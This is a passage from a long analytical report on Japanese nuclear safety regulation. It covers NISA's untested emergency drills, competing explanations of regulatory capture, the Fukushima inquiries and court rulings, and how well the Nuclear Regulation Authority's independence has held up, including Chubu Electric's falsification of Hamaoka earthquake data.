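NISA helped to make the emergency plans and would lead the response, and it also had to prepare the scenarios that tested both. A scenario based on a plan shares the plan's assumptions. If the plan relies on the off-site centre and on forecasts, participants in the drill travel to a centre that has power, and they receive the forecasts. Such a drill can reveal a wrong telephone number or an official who does not know the procedure, but not that the centre lacks a power supply that would survive an earthquake, because nobody turns the power off.

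NISA also had reasons to avoid drills in which the containment failed. Such a scenario would have implied that a real containment could break, which would have alarmed residents and raised the question of why the evacuation zone was so small. The NSC then treated the completed drills as evidence for the existing plan and a reason to wait before adopting the IAEA's zone, even though the drills had never tested the plan's assumptions.

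In the United States, the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluate emergency exercises and publish the results, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Emergency Preparedness and Response*. Outside evaluators would have made it harder for the Japanese government to hold drills for show, but if they had accepted NISA's scenario, they could only have judged how well people followed it. Finding the faults that mattered in 2011 would also have required someone other than NISA to choose which failures the scenario included.

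## Whether capture explains the failure

The Diet commission called the whole system regulatory capture, but the evidence of company involvement varies by episode. The NSC secretariat asked power companies to write the reasons for the 1993 blackout decision, whereas accounts of NISA's fight against the new evacuation zone, and of the drills it held to reassure residents, mention no utility. Other explanations cover much of the same record and point to different remedies. If companies bent the rules, the state should keep them away from the officials who write the rules, but if officials did not know enough, it should hire engineers, and keeping companies at a distance might make matters worse.

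| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by the industry | Regulators weaken or drop rules after companies object | NISA fought the evacuation zone with no sign of lobbying |
| A shared mission to promote nuclear power | Regulators protect the programme even when no company asks | The NSC, outside METI, let utilities draft its reasons in 1992 |
| Lack of expertise | Mistakes in both directions, which stop once someone explains the problem | NISA did not act on dangers it already understood |
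| Belief that plants were safe | Officials ignore warnings but have no reason to hide studies | The NSC decided not to publish its blackout report |
| National culture | Japanese operators and officials behave alike | Japan Atomic Power waterproofed Tokai Daini |
| Disputed science | Experts with nothing at stake also set the warnings aside | TEPCO put off cheap measures that did not depend on the dispute |

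The number of decisions that went the industry's way is misleading evidence of capture. An inquiry into a meltdown looks for decisions that left the plant vulnerable, so it will find mostly lenient ones, however the regulator behaved overall. Documents that show how officials reached a decision are better evidence.

### Industry pressure and the ministry's mission

NAIIC cited the "neutering" of revisions to the earthquake guideline and the improper discussions about regulating severe-accident measures as two examples of capture. *Lessons From Fukushima* quotes the commission's full text, which describes regulators looking for compromises that would keep up the appearance of regulation while existing reactors kept running. Because FEPC's lobbying was deliberate, these cases come close to Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture.

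However, NISA ordered Unit 1 to stay shut for a year over TEPCO's falsified records, which a wholly captured regulator would probably not have done. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the industry weakens rules that still do some good. NISA fits the weak form, a milder charge than NAIIC's, because it punished the falsification but gave way on expensive upgrades.

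METI also had its own reasons for wanting nuclear power. In his preface to the NAIIC report, Kurokawa dates the policy's momentum to the oil shocks of the 1970s, when Japan sought energy security. The private inquiry went back to the 1950s, when the state began to promote nuclear power as a "dream energy". An official who shared that aim had reason to protect the programme even without pressure from a utility. NAIIC itself described TEPCO as obeying METI and leaving the responsibility to it, which fits poorly with the idea that TEPCO had captured the ministry.

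The two explanations can be told apart only where the ministry and the utilities wanted different things. They rarely did on safety rules for existing reactors, because a shutdown hurt both. The 1993 decision comes closest to such a case, and it favours industry influence, because the NSC's secretariat was not responsible for the electricity business and still handed the drafting to the utilities. The 2006 dispute favours the ministry's mission, because NISA was defending METI's fuel programme and its own arrangements with local communities. Industry influence thus better explains the wording of technical rules, while the ministry's mission better explains NISA's fear of alarming residents.

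Some scholars focus on the company's incentives instead. In *A comparative institutional analysis of the Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2013), Masahiko Aoki and Geoffrey Rothwell compared the accident with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They argued that an entrenched electricity monopoly pursuing profit will not necessarily run its plants as safely as society would want unless it has an independent regulator or a very well-established safety culture. In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (2012), the Harvard law professor Mark Ramseyer argued that a power company has too little reason to prevent an accident whose damage would exceed its assets. Japanese law sets no ceiling on what a nuclear operator owes after an accident, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so someone else pays the rest.

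Ramseyer's argument explains why TEPCO would not act without an order, but not why NISA failed to give one. It also does not easily explain why Japan Atomic Power, a smaller company that would have run out of assets sooner, still paid for waterproof doors in 2008.

Florentine Koppenborg, in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023), attributes the stricter regulation after the 2012 reform to the new regulator's independence. If so, the old regulators' lack of independence mattered. But the reform changed both the law and the regulator's place in government, just after a disaster had shaken everyone involved, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the industry's influence from the ministry's.

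### Ignorance and the belief that plants were safe

A regulator that was merely weak could have left much the same record. Ignorant officials with no loyalties should make mistakes in both directions, sometimes approving a bad design and sometimes demanding an expensive safeguard that does nothing, but only if their information comes from several sources. If they learn only from the company, their judgments will tend to favour it even without lobbying. Much of NISA's behaviour, including its acceptance of the civil engineers' tsunami method in 2002, is consistent with this.

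The useful evidence about capture comes from cases where officials had the relevant information, as with the foreign blackout rules, the 2007 paper on IAEA standards and the missed backcheck deadline. Having more engineers would not have changed these cases unless the engineers also had a reason to use what they knew.

The regulators' weakness does explain some of their slowness. ICANPS found that NISA's staff had to give priority to domestic paperwork, and that its relations with foreign regulators amounted to a few exchanges of personnel with the IAEA and the NRC. This largely explains why NISA learned so little from the American security order, whose value its director for accident management did not grasp. The private inquiry also stressed that regulators had less money and technical knowledge than the utilities, and that the civil service trained generalists. NAIIC was therefore partly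 right to treat ignorance as a cause of capture.

Most of the inquiries share one explanation, the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. The government committee called this a "myth of safety" and attributed it to both the operators and the government. According to the private inquiry, officials dismissed Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as irrelevant because they considered Japanese technology superior, and treated the 1999 uranium plant accident as one operator's problem. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, listed several causes, including NISA's lack of independence from both industry and the ministries promoting nuclear power. They thought perhaps the most important cause was that many people in the field believed a severe accident was impossible.

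Some officials surely believed the plants were safe. But officials who sincerely thought a plant could survive a long blackout would not have needed to ask for arguments or keep the resulting report from other engineers. Hirose's warning about the "sleeping child" concerned public opinion, not whether a reactor might melt. The state had promised safety to the communities that hosted reactors, so any improvement looked like an admission that the promise had been false. That pressure would have continued even if every official had privately stopped believing the plants were safe.

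The utilities had spread assurances of safety for years, so the belief that nuclear plants were safe does not explain the failure independently of capture.

### "Made in Japan"

Kurokawa went further in his English preface, suggesting that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. According to the notes to *Lessons From Fukushima*, observers found his Japanese preface vaguer, with no direct mention of culture as a cause. *Lessons From Fukushima* left the preface out of its comparison because it did not necessarily reflect a consensus of the commission.

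Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, attacked the cultural explanation in the *Financial Times* in July 2012, objecting that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility. The preface also fits poorly with the rest of the report, in which the commission criticises named organisations for choices they could have made differently.

Behaviour inside Japan varied a good deal. TEPCO's civil engineers proposed a seawall to reluctant superiors. Okamura objected in an official meeting that the company had left out the Jogan earthquake. Yoshida's conduct is hard to describe as reflexive obedience, since he kept pumping seawater into Unit 1 on 12 March 2011 after TEPCO's head office asked him to stop.

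Another utility, Tohoku Electric, had built its Onagawa plant 14.8 metres above sea level after a former vice president, Yanosuke Hirai, pressed for a high site. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres did not overwhelm it. NAIIC visited Onagawa and Tokai Daini and called it a "lucky coincidence" that neither had a major accident. Even so, companies in the same country and under the same regulator chose differently, which national culture cannot explain.

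Japan was not the only country to have one government body both promote and regulate nuclear power. The United States did so through its Atomic Energy Commission until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A narrower version of the cultural explanation still holds. Kurokawa also described officials whose first duty was to defend their own organisation, and this habit had a visible source in how METI recruited and promoted its staff, which a government can change.

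### How much is hindsight

After a disaster, the warnings that came true stand out from those that did not. Before 2011, NISA focused mainly on earthquake shaking, with good reason, because an earthquake had damaged TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and nobody predicted a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima.

The government committee took this problem more seriously than NAIIC did. It wrote that, within the logic of public administration, the government's preparations for a tsunami off Fukushima had been "reasonable to a certain extent". But it also distinguished two meanings of "beyond assumptions", a phrase TEPCO and officials had used as a defence. The phrase can mean that even the best science could not have predicted an event, or that planners knew an event was possible but, with limited money, chose not to prepare for it. The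 committee concluded that the second meaning applied in this case.

Foreign specialists have mostly rejected the defence. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015), the tsunami researchers Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu argued that TEPCO's hazard analysis contained mistakes that almost no one experienced in tsunami engineering would have made. They also found that the tsunami estimates for neighbouring nuclear plants differed widely for no good reason. Acton and Hibbs, also writing after the accident, concluded that the plant could have withstood the tsunami if TEPCO and NISA had followed international best practice.

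Considering only what people wrote or did before 11 March 2011 reduces the risk of hindsight. The remaining evidence includes the 2006 study group's paper, the doors at Tokai Daini and the outside experts' advice to the NSC in 2008, none of which depended on knowing how large the earthquake would be. Concern about hindsight weakens the claim that TEPCO should have built a wall high enough for the actual wave, but it does much less to excuse the lack of watertight rooms and spare batteries.

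### What the four inquiries said about the regulators

*Lessons From Fukushima* attributes the term regulatory capture only to the Diet commission. The other inquiries explained the regulators' failure in different ways.

| Inquiry | Main account of the regulators | Uses "regulatory capture" |
|---|---|---|
| Diet commission | Collusion with the companies, made worse by ignorance and by NISA's place in METI | Yes |
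| Government committee | Too few staff, weak safety culture, a myth of safety | No |
| Private inquiry | A myth of safety that grew out of state promotion, a gap in resources, unclear roles | No |
| TEPCO | They had approved its measures, and NISA had not passed on the American order | No |

The Diet commission and the government committee disagreed less than their wording suggests. The committee recommended that the new regulator be independent and separate from the promotion of nuclear power, which would make little sense if staffing had been the only problem. Yet the committee barely discussed the close ties between officials and utilities. *Lessons From Fukushima* finds this remarkable because the Liberal Democratic Party had expected the cabinet's inquiry to blame its governments for those ties.

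The inquiries differed partly because they had different evidence. Only the Diet commission could compel NISA to hand over the blackout papers, the best proof of deference that anyone found, and few officials in a voluntary interview would admit that a company had written their reasons. TEPCO's inquiry conducted hundreds of interviews but had little outside oversight. Genki Yagawa, who chaired its outside review panel, said he had attended none of them and compared his role to that of a private tutor without authority.

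### The courts

Japanese courts have heard three kinds of case about the accident. Evacuees sued the state and TEPCO, a citizens' panel brought a case against TEPCO executives, and TEPCO shareholders sued the same executives and some of their colleagues.

The leading case on the state's liability is a Supreme Court judgment of 17 June 2022, in four suits by about 3,700 people. Three of the four high court rulings under appeal had held the state liable, and the Supreme Court reversed them by three votes to one. It assumed that the METI minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant on the basis of the 2002 forecast. The majority thought TEPCO would probably have responded by building a seawall to stop the wave it had calculated in 2008. But the actual earthquake was far larger than the estimate assumed, its tsunami came from a wider front, and the water around the main buildings was about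 twice as deep. The majority concluded that the wall would have let in a large amount of seawater and that a similar accident would probably have followed. It did not decide whether the state should have foreseen the tsunami.

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the minister should have acted on the forecast and that a proper order would have required TEPCO to make the buildings watertight as well as plan a wall. He thought those measures together would probably have prevented the accident.

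Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court majority. On 26 December 2023 the Tokyo High Court reversed a 2018 ruling against the state, and the evacuees' lawyer called its reasoning a "copy and paste" of the Supreme Court's, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. The same court ruled on another group's claim on 26 January 2024. According to the Justice Ministry's summary, the judges rejected the claim based on the 2002 forecast because they could not find that an order would have averted the accident, even if the state could have foreseen the tsunami. On the Jogan earthquake, they held that nobody could have foreseen a wave above the plant's ground level.

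On 10 March 2023 the Sendai High Court, hearing a case from the city of Iwaki, found that the minister's failure to issue an order was a serious breach of duty. It still rejected the claim against the state because it could not say for certain that an order would have prevented the accident.

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced a criminal trial. The charge was professional negligence causing deaths and injuries, chiefly the deaths of 44 patients in the evacuation. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Katsumata, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, another former executive. It reasoned that only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to require a shutdown. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for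 ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* noted that this conflicted with a civil ruling from the previous year.

Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final on 5 March 2025. Masahide Maeda (2025), an emeritus law professor, wrote in a commentary that the decision was to be expected from existing case law on negligence.

That civil ruling came in the shareholders' suit on 13 July 2022, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The court accepted that it was reasonable to ask the JSCE to study the forecast, but held that it was unreasonable to leave the plant unprotected in the meantime and that waterproofing could have prevented the accident. On appeal, the shareholders raised their claim to 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

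*The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a Nippon.com article, reports that the Tokyo High Court rejected the plaintiffs' entire claim on 6 June 2025, holding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami. But the judges also said that those with the power to order precautions should bear a "great social responsibility", according to Greens Japan (2025), a party that protested against the ruling.

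The same Nippon.com article reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the evacuees' appeals in nine suits on 22 January 2026. The education ministry, which hosts the government's panel on nuclear compensation, lists eight suits in *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), with 1,904 plaintiffs in total at the high court stage. The rulings that became final order TEPCO to pay damages and find the state not liable.

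Later cases have gone the same way. Nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports that 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO at the Sapporo High Court on 18 August 2026 and withdrew their claims against the government. On 2 September the Osaka District Court rejected 221 evacuees' claims against the state, again because it found that regulation would hardly have averted the accident. It awarded some of them about 90 million yen in total from TEPCO. The evacuees had asked for 2.9 billion yen, and Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, adds that they intend to appeal. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO must again pay compensation after the Sendai High Court ruled on 16 October in a suit by residents of Tsushima, a district of Namie.

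### Why a court's question differs from an inquiry's

To hold the state liable for failing to regulate, a court has to find that an order would very probably have prevented the harm. It therefore has to imagine one particular order and follow it through. An inquiry can ask whether a long series of decisions left the public badly protected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator missed five chances to act, and that each would have had a 30% chance of averting the accident. No single omission would satisfy a court. But if the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of the five would have worked is

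1 − 0.7⁵ = about 0.83.

The true figure would be lower, because a tsunami that defeated one measure might also defeat another, but the two questions would still have different answers.

The remedy a judge considers also matters, because justifying the shutdown of a power station takes much stronger evidence than justifying the installation of watertight doors. The criminal court considered a shutdown and acquitted the defendants, while the district court in the shareholders' suit considered waterproofing and held the executives liable on much the same facts about the forecast.

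The Supreme Court's reasoning is also awkwardly circular. The majority inferred what the minister would have ordered from how Japan normally protected plants at the time, which was to keep the sea off the site with walls. By accepting such narrow protection for years, regulators made it easier for the state to argue later that an order would not have helped. Miura avoided this problem by asking what an adequate order would have contained.

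None of these courts had to decide whether NISA served the utilities. Even a captured regulator could win a case on the ground that an order would have come too late or required too little to prevent the accident, so the rulings are weak evidence against capture. They are better evidence against the assumption, which NAIIC sometimes seems to make, that an order would certainly have saved the plant.

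### A regulator without the industry's influence

If the utilities had not lobbied officials or drafted text for regulators from the early 1990s on, and everything else had stayed the same, NISA would still have belonged to METI. It would have had the same few inspectors and the same science, and there would still have been no general rule requiring existing reactors to meet new safety standards.

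Without the companies' objections, the blackout working group would probably have recommended some requirement, since it seems to have been heading that way. It would most likely have copied the American rule, which would not have protected the batteries from flooding.

Even without capture, NISA would have had no tsunami specialists of its own in 2002, so it would have asked the professors, who disagreed. Like the Central Disaster Management Council, it would probably have set the 2002 forecast aside, and it would have accepted a design height of around six metres.

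The backcheck is where capture is most likely to have made a difference. An agency with no wish to spare the utilities would have had little reason to let the June 2009 deadline slip, and TEPCO's civil engineers did not believe that the plant could pass with the old tsunami height. Enforcing the deadline would have left up to 21 months to protect the plant before the tsunami. A seawall probably would not have been ready by then, but the doors and barriers at Tokai Daini took less than ten months.

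NISA could have demanded such work under the Electricity Business Act, which let the METI minister order an operator to meet technical standards, although the limits of that power were open to dispute. NISA is much less likely to have ordered a shutdown. In June 2010 the cabinet adopted an energy plan that called for at least 14 new reactors by 2030, and METI was in charge of carrying it out.

Without capture, TEPCO would more likely than not have had some waterproofing in place by March 2011. The odds that it would have saved the reactors are closer to even, because TEPCO would have designed it for the shallower flood in its 2008 estimate. If the batteries and switchgear had stayed dry in even one or two units, the operators would have had working gauges and more time.

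Very little would have changed outside the plant. NISA would still have opposed the five-kilometre zone, written drills in which the containment held, and treated the American order as a measure against aircraft attacks. Residents of Namie would have had the same evacuation plan.

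## The Nuclear Regulation Authority and how its independence has held up

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened on 19 September 2012 and replaced both NISA and the NSC. The Diet had passed the law creating it on 20 June, two weeks before NAIIC published its recommendations, but parliament was reacting to many of the same complaints. On most points, the law went part of the way toward what the commission recommended.

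### Legal status

NAIIC wanted a regulator whose chain of command was independent of the operators and of government bodies that promote nuclear power. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group, quotes this condition in its 2026 statement *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* and doubts that the NRA still meets it.

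The cabinet had first proposed an agency inside the environment ministry that would answer to the minister. The Liberal Democratic Party and its ally Komeito, then in opposition, insisted on a commission under Article 3 of Japan's law on government organisation. Unlike the NSC, which could only make recommendations, such a commission makes its own rules and decisions. It belongs to a ministry, but the minister cannot overrule it.

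The NRA gets its budget through the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. The prime minister can give orders in a nuclear emergency, but the law excludes technical judgements about reactor safety. On 12 March 2011, Kan's question about seawater held up a decision in his office. Under the new law, the NRA would have to settle that question.

No minister has openly overruled the NRA since 2012, so the agency has kept its formal independence. But parliament can change its powers, and did so in 2023.

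### The commissioners

The prime minister appoints the NRA's chairman and four other commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The law bars anyone who runs or works for a nuclear business from these posts. In July 2012 the government added a guideline against appointing people who had held such jobs in the previous three years. NAIIC had wanted the Diet to make the final choice, after advice from a third party.

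Three of the first five commissioners had close ties to organisations that the NRA would regulate. Shunichi Tanaka, the chairman, had been a senior manager at the state's nuclear research institute. Toyoshi Fuketa came from its successor, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs its own reactors. Kayoko Nakamura worked for an association that handles radioactive waste. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations argued that Fuketa and Nakamura did not meet the government's own criteria for appointment. The other two were Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who had refused to rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and Kenzo Oshima, a diplomat who had served on NAIIC. The prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, used an exception in the law to appoint all five without a vote in the Diet, which did not consent until February 2013.

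Shimazaki and Oshima left in September 2014. One of their successors, the nuclear engineer Satoru Tanaka, had received research money from the industry and had recently sat on the board of its main association. The environment minister said he had not applied the 2012 guideline, which a previous government had written. The guideline is a weak safeguard because each new cabinet can ignore it.

Still, a commissioner's career has been a poor predictor of how strict the NRA is. Fuketa, whose appointment critics had opposed, chaired it from 2017 to 2022, and in those years it made some of its toughest decisions against the utilities.

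### The no-return rule

NAIIC wanted the no-return rule to apply without exception. The law included the rule, but for the first five years it allowed exceptions for compelling reasons, taking account of an official's wishes and aptitude. The government also interpreted the ban as covering only the offices that promote nuclear power, not whole ministries, so an official from METI could return to another part of the ministry.

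The NRA's first embarrassment came within months of its founding. In January 2013 Tetsuo Nayuki, a senior official at its secretariat, met Japan Atomic Power alone and gave the company an unpublished draft report on geological faults under its Tsuruga plant. The NRA removed him and sent him back to the education ministry, an odd punishment because that ministry promotes nuclear research.

The rule does not restrict where officials come from. In July 2022, for the first time, people who had started their careers at METI filled all three of the secretariat's most senior posts. They could not expect to return to the ministry's nuclear offices, so they had one less reason to please those offices, but they had spent years learning the ministry's view of nuclear power. This background should matter less as the NRA promotes people it recruited itself.

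The rule may also discourage officials from joining the agency if doing so closes off part of their later career. In early 2026 an IAEA team recommended that the government give the NRA more flexibility in recruiting and moving staff, according to the NRA's report for the 15th anniversary of the accident (2026).

### Open meetings and records

The NRA adopted a narrower policy on minutes than NAIIC had recommended. Its commissioners deliberate in public and online. Its staff publish records of their meetings with operators, and at least two officials must attend each meeting, a rule Nayuki had broken. The policy did not at first cover meetings with METI.

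Investigators also interviewed Shunichi Tanaka about this openness for the private investigation, ten years after the accident, for which Okuyama studied TEPCO. In its conclusion, *Creating the "shape of this country"*, Kazuto Suzuki reports Tanaka's view that the public would grow suspicious of talks behind closed doors, and that companies "couldn't say anything peculiar" with people watching.

Open meetings are less useful if the commissioners have settled the matter beforehand. In 2020 the *Mainichi* newspaper reported that NRA members had met officials privately in December 2018 to choose how to handle a higher estimate of volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants, days before discussing it in public. The NRA denied that the private meeting had made the decision. Suzuki wrote that, if the report was true, the NRA had not changed from the old system. This overstates the case, because the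 NRA ordered Kansai Electric to redo its assessment in June 2019, and NISA never gave TEPCO such an order over its tsunami estimates. But the company's reactors kept running in the meantime, and the public meeting did not show how the commissioners had come to prefer that course.

### JNES

NAIIC wanted staff who met international standards and a regulator that combined scattered functions. In March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, NISA's technical support body, which roughly doubled the secretariat to about 1,000 people. The secretariat now has more than 1,100. The NRA still relies on the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose reactors it regulates, for some research.

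The merger put engineers who could check a company's calculations inside the body that decided on its licence. JNES had already done such checks for NISA, for example at Tomari in 2008. The NRA later chose not to recalculate one utility's estimate of earthquake shaking at its Hamaoka plant, and this had serious consequences.

### Backfitting

Parliament adopted the backfit rule that NAIIC had asked for. Since July 2013, the law has required owners to keep existing reactors up to current standards, and the NRA can order a reactor to shut down if it does not meet them. The standards that took effect that month also cover severe accidents.

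The hardest test of the backfit rule concerned a bunkered backup control centre that every plant must have in case of a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. The NRA gave owners five years to build it, then eased the timetable by counting the five years from its approval of each reactor's detailed construction plan. In April 2019 three utilities told the NRA they would still be late, and it refused them more time. Kyushu Electric had to shut down Unit 1 of its Sendai plant in March 2020, and other reactors followed.

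The best single piece of evidence for the NRA's actual independence is that it stopped reactors for missing a deadline, even though they had already passed its safety review and the shutdowns were costly for their owners. In a closely comparable case, NISA had let TEPCO put off its backcheck from 2009 to 2016.

The law lets the NRA set the length of each grace period, so the agency can still be lenient. It was stricter about the control centres than it had been about the ash.

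### The 40-year limit

NAIIC asked for criteria to decide when a reactor should close. In June 2012 the Diet limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with a single extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. The government at the time said extensions would be highly exceptional. By mid-2024 the NRA had approved eight and refused none, although in 2015 the owners of five old reactors chose to close them rather than pay for the upgrades.

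The utilities wanted the limit on reactors' operating lives to exclude the years they stood idle. In July 2020 the NRA said that how long Japan should use its reactors was a question of energy policy, on which it should not comment. It would judge only whether an ageing reactor was safe. This position was defensible, since no physical change makes a reactor unsafe when it turns 40, but it left METI room to relax the limit.

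In August 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked officials to work out how to extend reactors' lives. That December CNIC used documents from a whistleblower to reveal that the NRA's secretariat had been discussing the change with METI's energy agency since July, before the commissioners had considered it. The secretariat admitted to seven meetings, for which it had kept no minutes, but denied coordinating policy with METI.

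NAIIC had wanted minutes kept of exactly this kind of contact. The NRA's policy covered only operators, so the staff had broken no rule by keeping none. The NRA then extended the policy to ministries that promote nuclear power. The commissioners had regarded reactor lifetimes as a matter for METI since 2020, so the meetings probably did not change their view. But the meetings let officials of both bodies shape the new system before anyone outside could object.

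On 13 February 2023 the commissioners approved the new system by four votes to one, although they normally decide by consensus. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it, arguing that no new scientific finding had prompted the change and that it did not improve safety. He also pointed out that leaving time spent under review out of the count would let a reactor with a longer review run until it was older. Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted in favour but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the discussion.

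The law, which parliament passed in May 2023, moved the 60-year limit from the reactor regulation law, which the NRA enforces, to the Electricity Business Act, which METI enforces. With METI's permission, a reactor that stood idle for 12 years because of the post-accident reviews can now run until 72 years after it started. Ishiwatari's objection has some force because parts of a plant, such as its concrete and cables, age even when the plant is shut down, though neutrons damage the reactor vessel only while the reactor runs.

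In return, owners must obtain the NRA's approval for a plan to manage ageing once a reactor reaches 30 years, and again at least every ten years. The system took full effect on 6 June 2025. By March 2025 the NRA had approved 11 of the 12 plans that owners needed by the June start date, according to the summary of its annual report for fiscal 2024. The NRA can still close an old reactor on safety grounds, but the ministry that promotes nuclear power now controls the limit on operating life, which was previously fixed and did not depend on anyone's judgement.

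### What parliament did not adopt

NAIIC's first recommendation was a permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator, advised by independent experts. The lower house set up a special committee on nuclear issues in January 2013 and added a board of outside advisers in 2017. But the advisers had no investigative staff, and special committees are not permanent. By November 2026, the lower house committee that dealt with nuclear matters also handled reconstruction after the 2011 disaster. The NRA reports to the Diet every year, but it writes the report itself.

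Besides this oversight body, parliament did not adopt:

- the Diet's final say in choosing commissioners
- a no-return rule without exceptions
- a standing system of independent commissions to investigate unresolved nuclear questions

The lack of an outside body to oversee the NRA probably matters most. NAIIC obtained the papers on the 1993 blackout decision because it could demand them. Nobody outside the NRA has since had both the legal power and the technical staff to examine its work like that. The 2018 ash meeting and the 2022 contacts with METI became public through leaks.

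### Restart reviews, a refusal and an operating ban

Every reactor had to pass a review against the 2013 standards before it could restart. Kyushu Electric applied for Sendai Unit 1 in July 2013 and got its main permit in September 2014. Hokkaido Electric applied for Tomari Unit 3 on the same day but did not get its permit until 30 July 2025, 12 years later. By September 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

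A review can take a long time because the regulator is strict or slow, or because the company cannot answer its questions. At least two of these reasons applied to Tsuruga Unit 2, which the NRA refused to approve. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, had waterproofed Tokai Daini before the accident. The 2013 standards forbid important buildings above a fault that may have moved in the past 120,000 years or so, and in May 2013 a panel of experts concluded that a fault beneath the reactor could be active. The company disagreed and applied for a review in 2015. In 2020 the NRA found that the company had overwritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents, and the review stopped for long periods.

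After the company submitted a corrected application in August 2023, the NRA held eight review meetings and visited the site twice. It refused the application on 13 November 2024, the first refusal under the new standards. Ishiwatari, who had led the geological review, and Satoru Tanaka had retired two months earlier, but their replacement did not change the outcome. The NRA could have kept the review open, so the refusal suggests it was willing to make a decision that hurt a utility.

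The NRA faced a different kind of test at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, where it had passed Units 6 and 7 in December 2017. In September 2020 a TEPCO employee entered the control room with a colleague's identity card. TEPCO told the NRA's secretariat the next day, but the secretariat did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. During those months, the commissioners approved safety rules that contained TEPCO's promises about its fitness to run the plant.

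Further failures came to light, including broken equipment for detecting intruders. In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented it from starting a reactor. The ban lasted until 27 December 2023, and Unit 6 started up in January 2026. The commissioners acted firmly once they knew the facts, but for four months they had depended on what their own staff chose to tell them, and their independence from METI and the utilities did not protect them against that.

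### The Hamaoka data

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on the coast of Shizuoka Prefecture, above the expected source of a very large earthquake in the Nankai Trough. All its reactors have been shut since 2011. To restart Units 3 and 4, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. The NRA accepted its estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

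Engineers make such estimates partly by simulating an earthquake many times, with random elements that make each run's wave somewhat different. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves and took the one closest to their average as representative. But its staff first chose the wave they wanted and then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

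An example with invented figures shows why the trick is hard to see. Suppose unselected runs average 1,000 gal, with about two-thirds falling between 800 and 1,200. If the runs follow a bell curve, roughly one in seven gives between 600 and 800. A company that does 140 runs will therefore have about 19 in that range, averaging around 720. It can present these with a wave of 720 gal, and the regulator will see a consistent set with its representative wave in the middle.

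The regulator could detect the fraud by doing 20 runs of its own. The average of 20 honest runs varies by about

200 / √20 ≈ 45 gal,

so it would rarely fall more than 90 gal from 1,000. A claimed average of 720 would be far outside that range. However carefully the regulator read the company's documents, it would not learn this.

The NRA did not run such a check and learned of the fraud from an outside informant, who used the same reporting system Sugaoka had used to write about TEPCO.

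| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 2012 at the latest | Falsification begins at Chubu |
| 2014–2015 | Chubu applies for reviews of Units 3 and 4 |
| 2019 and 2021 | Whistleblowers raise concerns, and senior management dismisses them |
| September 2023 | The NRA accepts the estimate of shaking |
| February 2025 | An outside source informs the NRA |
| May 2025 | The NRA's secretariat begins questioning Chubu |
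| 18 December 2025 | Chubu tells the NRA that its own inquiry has confirmed misconduct |
| 5 January 2026 | Chubu makes the matter public |
| 14 January 2026 | The NRA orders Chubu to report the facts and stops the review |
| September 2026 | Outside lawyers report, Chubu withdraws its applications, and its president and chairman resign |

The secretariat handled the tip better than the old trade ministry had handled Sugaoka's, which took two years to produce a public result. The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports that the secretariat interviewed the whistleblower and met Chubu several times before the company admitted the misconduct.

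The outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. They could not judge the other 17 because they lacked documents, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. Chubu also tampered with evidence during the investigation. The NRA's secretariat said that after its questioning began in May 2025, the company retroactively collected and rewrote data affecting 69 of the 225 assessments, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

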